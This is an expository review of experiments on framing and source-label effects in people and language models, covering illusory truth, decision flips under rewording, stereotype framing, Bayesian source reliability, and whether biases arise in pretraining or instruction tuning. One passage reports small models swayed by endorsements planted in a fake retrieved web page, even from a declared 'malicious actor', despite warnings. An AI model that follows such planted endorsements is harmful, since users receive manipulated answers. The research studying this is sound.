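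The researchers wrote 100 new statements, such as "The Slateford Aqueduct has 100 arches". Each participant rated 32 of them in a first round and 32 in a second, with 16 appearing in both. The ratings, from 1 to 6, were for how true, interesting, important or cheerful a statement was. GPT-3 had no memory of earlier requests, so the second-round prompt began with a list of its first-round ratings.

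The table shows how much a rating rose in the second round if the participant had already rated the statement on a *different* scale.

| Second-round rating | People | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | +0.26 | +0.54 |
| Interest | −0.03 | −0.20 |
| Cheerfulness | −0.04 | +0.03 |
| Importance | −0.11 | 0.00 |

Only the two truth figures differ reliably from zero. The effect looks twice as large in GPT-3, but that estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.95.

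Repetition helped doubtful statements most. Griffin and colleagues described this with the equation

r′ = r + a + b(r − 3.5),

where r is a statement's average rating without repetition, r′ is its rating with repetition, and 3.5 is the middle of the scale. For people, a was 0.26 and b was −0.15. A statement that scored 2.5 when new would therefore rise by 0.41 points, and one that scored 4.5 would rise by only 0.11. GPT-3 showed the same pattern, with b at −0.18, but its individual statements scattered much more widely around the line.

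People and GPT-3 gave similar ratings on average, but they rated some statements very differently. GPT-3 gave "Spiders have exactly six legs" the highest possible truth rating, 6.0, while people gave it 2.0.

Neither people nor GPT-3 showed an effect when both rounds used the same scale. This is weak evidence that they are similar, because GPT-3's prompt listed its earlier ratings, and copying the earlier truth ratings would produce no change on average. The list may also have affected the main result, since GPT-3's prompt contained the earlier statements while people had to rely on memory.

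### Blaming politicians and immigrants

Griffin and colleagues' other experiment repeated a study by Bos and colleagues, in which 7,286 people in 15 countries read a news article about a coming fall in purchasing power. One version was neutral, and the others blamed politicians, immigrants or both. The versions that assign blame add claims, so this is emphasis framing. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with the article's message and how willing they were to act on it, for instance by sharing the article.

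The researchers gave GPT-3 prompts that looked like partly completed surveys, which listed an invented person's age, country, politics and sense of being unfairly treated. They collected answers for 2,153 such people.

| Effect of the article's wording | People | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Blaming politicians, on agreement | +0.08 | +0.48 |
| Blaming immigrants, on agreement | −0.12 | −0.93 |
| Blaming politicians, on willingness to act | +0.04 (not significant) | +0.46 |
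| Blaming immigrants, on willingness to act | −0.24 | −1.09 |

Bos and colleagues expected that blaming immigrants would make the article more persuasive, but it made it less so. GPT-3 reproduced this result, but the effect on agreement was almost eight times as large as in people. Answers also varied only about half as much among the simulated people as among the real ones.

Blaming politicians or immigrants raised willingness to act more among people who felt unfairly treated. GPT-3 did not reproduce this pattern. It gave higher ratings overall when the survey described such a person, but the version of the article made no more difference than usual. Of twelve effects that the researchers checked, three were significant in both people and GPT-3, always in the same direction. Three were significant only in GPT-3, two only in people, and four in neither.

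Bos and colleagues published their study in 2020, so GPT-3's training text may have included it. The illusory truth experiment is better evidence because its statements were new, although the training text could still have described the effect in general.

Griffin and colleagues considered several explanations, which can be true at the same time. One, which they call the "parrot" explanation, is that human writing contains traces of people being influenced, such as treating often-repeated statements as true, and the model reproduces those traces. Another is that the model shows a regularity that was never in its training text, because it learned something incorrectly. They suggest testing the parrot explanation by changing the training text, but did not do so.

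### Product reviews with a sting in the tail

Both of those experiments were about truth or agreement. The largest direct comparison of people and newer models was only about sentiment, meaning whether a sentence is positive or negative overall. For *Comparing the Framing Effect in Humans and LLMs on Naturally Occurring Texts*, Lior, Naccache and Stanovsky (2025) took 1,000 sentences from Amazon reviews, half clearly positive and half clearly negative, and had GPT-4 add a clause of the opposite sentiment to each. Their example is "I won the highest prize, although I lost all my friends on the way".

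Five people judged each extended sentence, and the researchers counted how many sided with the added clause. They compared these counts with the answers of eleven models. The paper's January 2026 revision includes GPT-5-mini.

The correlation with people was higher for newer GPT models, rising from 0.52 for GPT-3.5 to 0.57 for GPT-4o and 0.61 for GPT-5-mini. But GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o had the lowest correlations of the eleven models, and GPT-5-mini only matched some fairly small open-weight models. Among the Llama and Mistral models, larger ones were closer to people than smaller ones, while for Google's Gemma models it was the other way round.

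A correlation of 0.61 accounts for about 37% of the variation in people's judgements. Five votes per sentence are a rough measure, so even a model that judged exactly like the average person would have a correlation below 1.

For people and ten of the eleven models, a positive clause changed the verdict on a negative sentence more often than a negative clause changed the verdict on a positive one. GPT-4o was the exception.

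Where people were unanimous and GPT-5-mini disagreed with them, the model tended to give more weight to the negative part of the statement. People judged "I love it! But it's too expensive" positive, treating the price as a minor complaint, while GPT-5-mini judged it negative. When a sentence about the trauma of childhood abuse went on to mention a chance for resilience and growth, people tended to base their judgement on the hopeful clause, and GPT-5-mini on the trauma.

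Online workers sometimes let a chatbot do their tasks, so Lior and colleagues also had to make sure that they were comparing models with people. The workers' answers varied more than the models' did, which suggests that most were not produced by a chatbot. A small check was less clear, because eight graduate students working without AI agreed slightly more with the models than with the other people. Agreement with models therefore does not prove that someone used one.

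The results are less informative about bias than the word "framing" suggests, because the added clause contains new information. A reviewer who loves a product but finds it too expensive likes it less than one who only loves it. Much of the correlation may arise because people and models both understand the sentences.

### Which wordings affect models

In *Linguistic Framing in Large Language Models* (2024), Flusberg and Holmes adapted materials from experiments on people to test a wider range of wordings, including changes to single words, metaphors and grammar. Some of the effects found in people also appeared in models, but others did not.

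If information leakage explains an effect in people, a similar effect in a model need not be a fault. Knowing when writers say "half empty" and when they say "half full" helps a model predict what comes next in a text. A model that has learned this may draw the same conclusions from a wording as an attentive listener would. In that case, it would have learned how people use language from human text, rather than a mistake in their reasoning.

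### Decisions that flip

More recent experiments measure whether a new wording changes a model's decision. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Framing Matters*, built a test called FRAGILE from 24,070 scenarios about moral dilemmas, medical emergencies, court cases and conflicting personal duties. Each offers two options. After recording a model's choice, the researchers reworded the scenario or the options in one of three ways:

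- They told the story in terms of other values. "A post with harmful ideology", for example, became "a contested idea raising an open debate".
- They stressed the immediate consequences of one option and the distant consequences of the other.
- They described one option more vividly, so that "censor the post" became "hit censor, stopping it from spreading".

The researchers report that 28.6% of decisions flipped on average. A model's choice can also flip when someone rewords a scenario without slanting it, so they also measured how often plain paraphrases changed the decision. The table gives the share of decisions that flipped, with the figure for plain paraphrases in brackets.

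| Change of wording | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values | 39.9% (18.0%) | 36.3% (21.4%) | 47.2% (21.5%) |
| Time | 30.2% (23.3%) | 23.0% (15.9%) | 37.9% (19.8%) |
| Vividness | 17.4% (18.5%) | 8.6% (11.3%) | 14.0% (14.0%) |

Paraphrases alone flipped 11% to 23% of decisions, so well over half of the headline figure could be ordinary instability. Vivid wording caused no more flips than paraphrasing. Values had the clearest effect, adding 15 to 26 percentage points, but those rewordings are the least convincing as equivalents, because calling a post "a contested idea" drops the claim that it is harmful. Another model checked that the facts stayed the same, and its scores were high and agreed well with people's, though a strict reader might still object to treating the wordings as equivalent.

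The design also makes flips likely, because every slanted version favoured the option the model had not chosen. This is a fair test of how easily wording can overturn a decision, but the flip rate would be lower for wordings that people happen to use. The three models in the table are small and date from 2024, but Hwang and colleagues found the same patterns in larger and commercial models. They did not give the scenarios to people, so the experiment cannot show whether models flip more or less often than people do.

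Simple instructions to judge objectively made the models less consistent, raising the share of answers that flipped to between 51% and 53%. With two options, unrelated answers would also differ about half the time.

Their own method, VALIGN, changes the model's activations, much as Kumar and Chopra did to reduce deference to a source. It adds a direction that represents the model's own stated values and removes four directions along which changes of time and vividness shift the activations. It also tells the model to step back from urgency and emotion. Across all three kinds of wording, flips fell from 28.6% to 13.2% in Llama, from 21.9% to 18.2% in Mistral and from 32.3% to 21.1% in Qwen. The parts of the method depend on one another. In Llama, when the four directions were not removed, flips under changes of time rose to 45.6%, above the rate with no remedy. Fewer flips also do not mean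 better decisions, since a model that always repeated its first choice would never flip.

### Positive and negative questions about groups

A model can also seem fair under one wording of a question and biased under another. In *DeFrame*, Lim, Kim and Whang (2026) measured this in eight open-weight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They define framing disparity as the bias measured with positive wording minus the bias measured with negative wording. The table shows three of their tests for Gemma 3 12B.

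| Test | Positive wording | Negative wording |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotyped answers about disability (0 = none, 100 = always) | 17.1 | 43.7 |
| Harmful replies to requests involving stereotypes | 1.3% | 0.4% |
| Preference for non-binary people over men in yes-or-no decisions | 0.215 | −0.247 |

Models gave more stereotyped answers but fewer harmful replies when the wording was negative. Lim and colleagues think that models recognise a harmful stereotype less easily when a request puts it positively. When the model had to make decisions, the wording changed which group it favoured. Gemma's bias was about the same size with both wordings, so measuring only its size would not have shown the change.

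Most models moved in the same direction on the first two tests, so random variation alone doesn't explain the shift. But the direction depends on the task, so models have no general tendency to be harsher under negative wording. The two wordings are also not always equivalent. For example, Lim and colleagues pair "men are more rational than women" with "women are more emotional than men", but a person could believe one without the other.

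Their remedy, also called DeFrame, needs no access to the model's activations. The model answers, rewrites the question with the opposite slant, writes itself a short guideline for treating both versions alike, and then revises its answer. On the test of stereotyped answers, this reduced framing disparity by 92% and bias by 93% on average, but it takes four requests to the model instead of one.

A difference in tasks may explain why DeFrame succeeded here while instructions failed in the FRAGILE experiment. The stereotype questions leave out the information needed to answer them, so the right answer is always "Unknown", and a model that becomes more cautious improves under both wordings. A choice between two patients has no equivalent answer. DeFrame also lowered disparity on the other two tests, where caution helps less reliably.

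Lim and colleagues write that the bias probably comes from the training data and the training process, but they did not try to separate the two. They showed that current methods can make a model less sensitive to wording, but they had no human answers to compare with, so they could not show that the model got this sensitivity from people.

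## When a source label is evidence and when it misleads

Who made a claim can be a good reason to believe or doubt it, though researchers often call the effect of a source label a bias. Someone who ignored every source would trust a claim in a spam email as much as the same claim in a medical journal. Probability theory offers a standard for how much a source should count.

### What it is worth that someone said so

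By Bayes' theorem, the fact that a source made a claim should change a reader's belief in the claim as follows:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(source says it | true) / P(source says it | false).

Odds are the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 0.5 corresponds to odds of 1. The prior odds describe the reader's belief before hearing the source, and the posterior odds describe it afterwards. The final fraction, called the likelihood ratio, is the probability that the source would make the statement if the claim is true, divided by the probability that it would make the statement if the claim is false.

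Suppose a reader has no idea whether a tax cut created jobs and gives the claim a probability of 0.50. A spokesman for the party that passed the tax cut then says that it did create jobs. If he would say this with probability 0.95 were it true and 0.80 were it false, the likelihood ratio is about 1.19, and the reader's probability should rise only to 0.54. Now suppose the same statement comes instead from a politician who voted against the tax cut. If she would say it with probability 0.30 were it true and only 0.05 were it false, the ratio is 6, and the reader's probability should rise from 0.50 to 0.86.

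Silence is also evidence, but here the spokesman's silence is more informative than the opponent's. If he said nothing about jobs, the ratio would be 0.05/0.20, and belief should fall to 0.20. The opponent's silence would lower it only to 0.42, because she would probably have said nothing whether or not the claim was true.

Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, worked out how a source's reliability combines with the evidence it reports. A reader who is unsure whether a source is reliable should average over the two possibilities:

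P(report | true) = P(report | true, reliable) × P(reliable) + P(report | true, unreliable) × P(unreliable),

and do the same for the case in which the claim is false. This limits what a doubtful source can achieve. Say a reader thinks a source is 60% likely to be reliable, and that an unreliable source might as well toss a coin. Even if a reliable source never made a mistake, the report would have a probability of 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8 if the claim were true and 0.2 if it were false. From even odds, belief can then reach 0.8 and no more, however conclusive the evidence that the source says it has.

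Hahn and colleagues tested whether people reason in roughly this way. In one study, 97 sixth-form students read short dialogues, including one in which Dave tells Jimmy that a drug is safe because experiments found no side effects. Dave had read about either one experiment or fifty, in either the journal *Science* or a circular email. Students rated how convinced Jimmy should be. Ratings for fifty experiments in *Science* were higher than the separate effects of source and evidence would add up to.

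In the other experiment, 120 undergraduates rated their own belief that an energy drink works, before and after reading a text from either a consumer watchdog or a spam email. The source made a significant difference when the text relied on praise from athletes, but not when it cited laboratory tests or only praised the bubbles. With only 20 students per condition, the experiment could have missed smaller differences.

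The effect of a source label on a sensible reader's judgement can therefore depend on the text, so an interaction between source and text like those in Loi's experiments does not show that the rater has made a mistake.

Language models also discount hearsay somewhat. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, had models estimate the probability of a conclusion before and after a new piece of information. For example, wet ground and umbrellas suggest rain, but less so if a water-splashing festival is nearby. The new information began with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". Estimates moved in the right direction by 16 to 29 percentage points on average, and in 13 of 15 set-ups they moved 2 to 9 points less after "Someone said that". In several set-ups, hearsay also made estimates move the wrong way more often, which a simple discount does not explain. The test items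 have no correct probabilities, so nobody can tell whether the discount was the right size.

### Learning about the source from the claim

Readers seldom know how reliable a source is, and their best clue is often what it says. Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, give the example of Anna, who sees a distant acquaintance claim online that vaccinating children causes autism. Anna thinks this is false. If she already had some trust in the acquaintance, she should now believe the claim a little more and trust the acquaintance less.

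A model that the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann published in 2003 makes both changes at once. It assumes that a reliable source is always right, while an unreliable one makes the claim with a fixed probability *a*, whether or not the claim is true. If *h* is the reader's prior probability that the claim is true, and *r* the prior probability that the source is reliable, then

new belief = h(r + (1 − r)a) / [h(r + (1 − r)a) + (1 − h)(1 − r)a],

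new trust = hr / [hr + (1 − r)a].

If *a* is 0.5, the usual choice, and Anna starts with a belief of 0.05 in the claim and a trust of 0.60 in her acquaintance, then hearing the claim raises her belief to 0.17 and lowers her trust to 0.13. If the acquaintance had said something Anna thought 90% likely, her trust would have risen to 0.73.

The model leaves out liars, whose word should count against a claim. A rival model by Erik Olsson includes them, but it allows a reader who starts out suspicious enough to treat a source's true reports as evidence of the opposite. Merdes and colleagues conclude that neither model solves the underlying problem of how to establish a stranger's reliability from the stranger's own reports.

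An improbable report does not always damage its source's credibility. Any particular winning number in a fair lottery is very unlikely, yet a newspaper loses no credibility by printing it. McGrew (2025), in *Low prior probability and witness reliability*, explains that such a number is improbable only because it is so specific. *Testimony* (2003), a chapter in Bovens and Hartmann's book *Bayesian Epistemology*, discusses cases in which several independent witnesses who agree deserve more confidence when their story is odd than when it is ordinary. Unreliable witnesses are unlikely to tell the same odd story by chance.

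A source's reliability is also limited to certain subjects. In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026), five of six language models gave a source with a good record of predicting river levels more credit on other natural causes, but less or none on spirits. The models may have treated the record as irrelevant to spirits, or they may have assigned claims about spirits such a low probability that no endorsement could raise it much. The second explanation fits the results for one of them, Qwen.

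### Claims and arguments

A source can rightly affect whether a reader believes a claim, but it doesn't affect whether an argument is valid. One example is the argument that all copper alloys conduct electricity and brass is a copper alloy, so brass conducts electricity. If a metallurgist makes this argument, that is a reason to accept the premises, but the conclusion follows from them no matter who makes it.

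Few everyday arguments are so complete. Dave's argument rests on experiments that Jimmy cannot inspect, so Jimmy has to consider where Dave read about them. Hahn and colleagues use "argument strength" to mean how convinced a listener should be after hearing the argument, and in that sense the journal's name rightly makes Dave's argument stronger. An argument-strength rating as defined at the start, however, treats the premises as true, so the journal's name should not affect it.

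| Rating | When the source can rightly matter |
|---|---|
| Agreement | When the reader cannot check the facts, or cannot foresee whom a policy would help |
| Credibility | Nearly always, because the rating is partly about the source |
| Argument strength | When the text is vague and the author's identity clarifies what it means |

For mixed cases, Loi recommends that the rater ignore the source when checking the logic, consider it when judging any premise that must be taken on trust, and state which parts they judged in each way.

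### Two policies for an AI system

Loi compares two policies for how AI systems should treat sources. Under the one he calls Platonic, a model judges arguments on logic and evidence and, by default, ignores their source. The name comes from the philosopher Karl Popper's criticism of thinkers who claim privileged access to the truth.

Ignoring the source label is clearly right for a mathematical proof. It removes the advantage that famous authors have over unknown ones, and it is easy to audit, since changing the label should never change the score. Its main weakness is that it discards evidence when a model cannot check a claim itself. A model that strictly ignored labels would treat a claim the same way whether it came from a party's spokesman or from an opponent who conceded it reluctantly. Similarly, Loi thinks that an environmental group's admission that nuclear energy has benefits is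 different evidence from the same statement by a source expected to make it.

A defender of the Platonic policy could add exceptions to it, such as a rule that statements against the speaker's interest deserve extra weight. Loi objects that what people risk by disagreeing with their own group varies so much between groups and situations that the list of exceptions would never end. The two policies therefore differ mainly over whether anyone can specify good judgement of sources in advance. Rules that leave more to a model's judgement are harder to enforce, which counts in favour of the Platonic policy.

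Loi prefers the other policy, which he calls Liberal because it prescribes procedures instead of conclusions. Under this policy, a model may take the source into account, but it must disclose how, apply the same reasoning to all political sides, and reconsider when someone gives it good reasons. Loi decides whether a norm is acceptable by asking whether people who want shared inquiry to work could reasonably reject it, a test he adapts from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon.

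The Liberal policy gives extra credit to a statement against the speaker's interest only if the speaker really made it and it disadvantaged them in a way that bears on their reliability. An apparent concession can be a tactic. In his guide to persuasion, Robert Cialdini advises speakers to admit a weakness before presenting their strengths, because audiences take this for honesty.

The best argument for this policy is that AI systems mostly read things they cannot verify. Users also seem to want it. In a survey of 299 Americans reported in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues, 2026), most agreed that a model should change its answer more for a reliable source than an unreliable one.

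The most serious objection to a policy of letting models consider sources is that it also lets them stereotype. The label "a person from China" gives a nationality but no track record. A model that expects this person to hold the Chinese government's views treats an individual as a government spokesman. As a safeguard, Loi requires that expectations about a source rest on its actual commitments, record and public statements. Otherwise, he warns, the policy would reproduce what the philosopher Miranda Fricker calls epistemic injustice, in which people receive less credibility than they deserve because of prejudice.

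An unnamed person from China has no public record, so under this safeguard a model should disregard the nationality, as it would under the Platonic policy. The two policies differ only for sources with known commitments, such as parties and think tanks. But the safeguard is hard to check, because a model's expectations come from its training and its written reasons may not be the ones that produced its rating.

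DeepSeek's agreement with a statement on Taiwan's sovereignty fell to zero when a label attributed the statement to "a person from China", and neither policy would justify this. If the label was true, the author disagreed with the position the model expected, which is, if anything, a reason to believe the statement more. If the label was false, the author was unknown, and the model should have rated the statement much as before, unless it suspected deliberate deception.

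Another objection is that models may be poor judges of sources. In almost 670,000 trials, Ashkinaze and colleagues asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, then told them that one of 132 real news websites gave a different figure. When a more reliable and a less reliable site made the same claim, models changed their answer more for the more reliable one in only 51% or 52% of pairs. The size of the change had a correlation of 0.03 with the site's reliability and 0.07 with its popularity. Larger and newer models did no better, but the experiment included none newer than GPT-5.

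The models had some knowledge of the websites. When asked to rate them, they gave scores that correlated at 0.41 with published reliability ratings. Rating a site before answering also made them use their own assessment more, with a correlation of 0.46 between that rating and the size of the change. Asking a model to assess the source first is therefore an easy improvement, but it does not guarantee that the model will use its assessment properly.

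### When a source effect is a bias

A source effect alone does not prove bias, because accurate reasoning can produce a large one. Suppose a reader who wants only to be right thinks her own party's newspaper is 80% likely to be reliable and the rival party's 20%. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, with even odds and *a* at 0.5, her belief in a claim should be 0.90 if her own party's newspaper prints it and 0.60 if the rival's does, a difference of 30 points.

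Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, make a related criticism of experiments with party cues. Changing the party changes more than readers' motive to reach a conclusion they like, so researchers cannot attribute the result to that motive. In an experiment by Bronnikov, Tsakas and colleagues (2025), people read identical information about the likely winner of the 2024 US presidential election, attributed to different sources. How much they changed their beliefs depended mainly on how surprising the information was, and less on the source's credibility.

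The Bayesian standard can also be too lenient. It takes the reader's trust in a source as given, so a prejudiced reader can justify almost any source effect by assuming that a group is unreliable. Researchers cannot tell from the size of an effect alone whether it is a bias.

If a source label changes ratings of the strength of a complete and clear argument, that is strong evidence of bias. Readers in the experiment by Nahar and colleagues scored the logic of fallacious comments almost a point higher when a label attributed them to a human. A fallacy is equally bad whoever commits it, so the label should not have mattered. But the Austrian coders who used a party's name to interpret a vague sentence on immigration may have been right to do so.

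Unequal treatment of political sides is another sign that a label is misleading a rater. For example, a rater might credit left-wing groups for conceding a point to the right but mark down right-wing groups for conceding one to the left. The researcher still has to rule out that one side had more to lose by conceding, or that one source had a better record.

The clearest evidence comes from labels that the rater knows to be uninformative. Random assignment by the experimenter is not enough, because raters who don't know about it can reasonably take a label at face value. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, therefore told two small models, Qwen 3.5 2B and Gemma 4 E2B, how accurate a source was before it endorsed one of four answers. If the source is right with probability *r* and otherwise picks a wrong answer at random, its endorsement should multiply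 the odds of that answer by

3r / (1 − r).

An endorsement from a source with a stated accuracy of 25%, which is pure guessing, should change nothing, and below 25% it should make the endorsed answer less likely. But Qwen and Gemma both became more likely to choose the endorsed answer even when the stated accuracy was 25% or zero. Raising the stated accuracy from 5% to 95% should have multiplied the odds of choosing that answer by about 360, but it multiplied them by about 4.3 in Qwen and 1.5 in Gemma.

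In another test, an endorsement from "A malicious actor trying to mislead you" still raised the models' odds of choosing the endorsed answer by about half on average. The models avoided an answer when told "the answer is not (X)", so they could process a plain denial. Part of the effect may come from simply naming an answer, whoever endorses it. Larger models may do better, as GPT-6 Sol did when Zhang and colleagues swapped two sources' records.

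### When to hide the source

It is better to hide the source when the text contains everything the rater needs and the rating is supposed to measure the text alone. This applies to exam scripts, proofs, computer programs that can be tested, and much of a reviewer's work on a scientific manuscript. An editor can consider the author's record separately, but will count a Nobel prize twice if the reviewers have already raised their marks because of it.

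Hiding the name also makes sense when raters cannot ignore it on request. Cohen's students did not notice their party's influence, so asking them to set it aside would probably have achieved little. Guo and colleagues put endorsements inside what looked like a retrieved web page and added a warning not to trust it. The warning weakened the endorsements' effect on the two models but did not remove it. Deleting the author's name from a prompt is easy and works even if the model would not follow an instruction to ignore the name. This is a strong reason to leave out labels such as nationality, which provide little information about an individual and can do that person real harm.

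Hiding the source does more harm than good when the rater cannot check the claim. Without the source's name, a rater cannot tell fifty experiments reported in *Science* from fifty reported in a spam email. If the source is known to be untrustworthy, removing only its name leaves the claim without a warning, so it is safer to remove the claim too.

When both the argument and its source matter, a rater can score the argument before learning who made it, then use the source to judge how far to trust the premises. People must follow this order because they cannot forget a name once they have seen it. A language model can do the two steps in either order, as long as they are separate requests. Even without a name, a specialist may recognise the author from the style or references, and so might a model trained on the author's other work.

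## Pretraining or post-training: experiments on where biases arise

A language model could most obviously learn to give weight to source labels during pretraining. Human text mentions parties, newspapers and professions alongside particular views, and alongside praise or criticism, so a model predicts the text better if it learns these associations. After the words "The Greens demand", a passage about emissions is more likely than one about a larger army. After "According to a study in *Science*", the text is more likely to treat the claim as true than after "According to a chain email". When a prompt later attributes a statement to such a source and asks for a score, the label could make some scores more probable than others. Vallejo Vera and Driggers explained the effect of Austrian party names this way.

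Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, showed 12 models pairs of news stories with the same content but different outlets' names, and asked which story had higher journalistic standards. Models with strong preferences ranked the outlets similarly, perhaps because they had learned from much the same web pages. As a simple test of whether the rankings came from pretraining, the researchers counted how often each outlet's name appeared with the phrase "journalistic standards" in ten widely used collections of pretraining text. The counts did not explain the rankings. Fox News had a high count but ranked low, while the BBC and CNN had low counts but ranked high.

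This result rules out only the simplest version of the explanation, because the count does not distinguish pages that praise an outlet's standards from pages that attack them. Models could still have learned from what the pages say. In *Brand-as-Memory*, Liao and Cao (2026) gave vision-language models screenshots of news articles and changed only the newspaper's name. The model they studied most closely ranked eight outlets much as a professional rating service does, with a rank correlation of 0.88. That fits the idea that models learn reputations from text, but with only eight outlets, the true correlation could be anywhere from 0.26 to 1. Liao and Cao also did not trace the rankings to any training text.

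### Stronger biases after instruction tuning

Early experiments on other biases seemed to point to post-training. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Instructed to Bias*, compared base models with their post-trained versions on three biases known from people:

- the decoy effect, in which adding a clearly inferior third option makes one of the original two more attractive
- the certainty effect, in which people prefer a sure gain to a gamble that is worth more on average
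- belief bias, in which people judge an argument's logic by how believable its conclusion is

Each bias has a set of questions designed to trigger it and a set of similar control questions without the trigger. The bias score is the share of answers that pick a particular option on the trigger questions minus the share that pick it on the control questions. It runs from −1 to 1, and positive scores match the human bias.

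| Model | Certainty effect | Belief bias, valid arguments | Belief bias, invalid arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (base) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| GPT-3.5, instruction-tuned | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| GPT-3.5, also trained on human feedback | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.65 |
| T5 (base) | 0.09 | −0.03 | 0.03 |
| Flan-T5 (instruction-tuned) | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| Mistral (base) | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.31 |

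The decoy effect showed a less regular pattern, but in the other tests every post-trained model scored higher than its base model.

A score near zero does not prove that a base model lacks the bias, because a model that ignores the content of the question also scores zero. In the decoy test, for example, GPT-3 chose the last option almost every time. Itzhak and colleagues also had to measure the two kinds of model differently, using written answers for the post-trained models and the probabilities of the possible answers for the base models. When they gave Mistral's base model a few example questions with answers, its certainty score rose from 0.03 to 0.31, about the same as Mistral-Instruct's score without examples. The other base models' scores stayed low. The researchers left open whether post-training had created the biases or brought out something already there.

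### Swapping the instruction data

In 2025, Itzhak and colleagues tried to separate the effects of pretraining and post-training by swapping instruction data between models. They used two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and the public datasets that developers had already used to tune them. OLMo's dataset, Tulu-2, contains conversations between users and an assistant. T5's dataset, Flan, combines more than 1,000 language tasks. The researchers made twelve tuned models by tuning each model on each dataset with three random seeds, which determine chance features such as the order of the training examples.

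They scored each model on 32 biases and treated its scores as a point in a 32-dimensional space, where the distance between two points measures how much the models' biases differ. If instruction data shapes the biases, models tuned on the same data should be close together. If pretraining does, models with the same backbone (the pretrained model they started from) should be.

To compare the two groupings, the researchers calculated a silhouette score. For a single model, this is

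(b − a) / max(a, b),

where a is its average distance from the other models in its own group and b is its average distance from the models in the other group. The average over all models is near 1 for tight, well-separated groups and near 0 if the grouping means nothing. Grouping by backbone scored 0.104, grouping by instruction data 0.028, and random grouping 0.014. Only the grouping by backbone did significantly better than chance.

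Itzhak and colleagues conclude that pretraining is the main source of the biases, but the score of 0.104 for grouping models by backbone is low. The average distance was 1.18 between models with the same backbone and 1.33 between models with different ones, a difference of only about 11%. In a finer comparison, which used the scores on 6,000 separate scenarios, grouping by backbone scored 0.066 and grouping by instruction data scored 0.034. Both were significantly better than chance, so instruction data also had a detectable influence.

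As a check, the researchers analysed six fully tuned models that other groups had released, three built on Llama-2 and three on Mistral. Grouping the models by backbone again scored higher than grouping them by instruction data (0.096 against 0.014). This agrees with the main result but adds little support for it. Six models can be divided into two groups of three in only ten ways, so even a perfect separation would occur by chance one time in ten.

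The framing effect scores show both the main finding and a problem with it. The first two numeric columns are averages over three seeds.

| Backbone | Tuned on Tulu-2 | Tuned on Flan | Original fully tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.35 |
| T5 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.44 |

In the researchers' own models, the framing effect depended on the backbone and hardly at all on the instruction data. But in the original versions, T5 had a slightly larger effect than OLMo. To save computing time, the researchers used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model, and cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. Lighter tuning may leave more of the backbone's behaviour intact, so the experiment may understate the influence of full instruction tuning.

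Even if the backbone matters most, its pretraining text may not be the cause. OLMo and T5 also differ in size and architecture. T5 processes the prompt in a separate part of the network before it generates an answer, while OLMo handles both in one sequence. Llama-2 and Mistral are much more alike in design, so architecture is less likely to explain the difference between them, but that comparison includes only six models.

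The biases were also hard to see in the base models. T5's belief bias on valid arguments went from −0.03 before tuning to 0.50 after, and OLMo's went from 0.04 to −0.32. Itzhak and colleagues assume that pretraining leaves a "latent bias" that tuning brings out. The results are consistent with this idea, but also with pretraining only determining how a model responds to tuning.

None of the 32 biases is a source effect. One of the closest is in-group bias, the tendency to favour members of one's own group. T5 tuned on Flan scored −0.04, −0.08 and 0.67 for this bias in three runs that differed only in the random seed, so the experiment gives little evidence about where a preference for group labels would come from.

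### "Love" and "Freedom"

Another experiment, on reward models, found a tendency that was already visible in base models and survived later training. Developers use reward models in post-training to score a chatbot's answers. They usually build one by taking a language model and training it on pairs of answers to give a higher score to the one people preferred.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, had reward models score every word in their vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Two of the models came from the same developer and were trained on the same preference data, but the one built on Google's Gemma gave its top scores to versions of "Love" and the one built on Meta's Llama to versions of "Freedom". More generally, Llama-based reward models favoured words about individual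 achievement, and Gemma-based ones favoured words about relationships.

The researchers then trained their own reward models on Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. The gap narrowed early in training but remained after a run with about 77,000 pairs of answers. With roughly 100,000 pairs, it largely disappeared, but a model built on Qwen still differed from both. The researchers had started from instruction-tuned versions of Llama and Gemma, but they found the same difference in the word probabilities of the base models, so instruction tuning alone may not explain it.

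This is good evidence that post-training can leave earlier tendencies in place. It doesn't show which training text made Llama favour "Freedom", or whether preferences about sources persist in the same way.

### Learning which sources to believe

Showing that a model can learn to trust a source from text alone requires controlling how reliable that source is in the training text. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) did this in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, using invented sources and Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters.

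The researchers replaced the names of famous people with random strings, so that Cleopatra might become "xyz". The first round of training contained questions and answers about these people, such as what xyz did for a living, and definitions that paired each string with a name. Every definition began with one of two tags, also random strings. Definitions with the reliable tag agreed with the answers, so if xyz was defined as Cleopatra, the answers about xyz were true of Cleopatra. Definitions with the unreliable tag always gave the wrong name, so the answers did not fit the person named.

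The second round contained definitions of new strings, some with the reliable tag and some with the other, but no questions. Afterwards, the model answered questions about the new strings better if their definitions had carried the reliable tag. The difference was small but persisted across 20 repetitions. The model had therefore learned in the first round to take in more from one source than from the other, and it continued to do so in the second round although nothing there rewarded it. The tags were meaningless strings, so only their past accuracy could have caused the difference.

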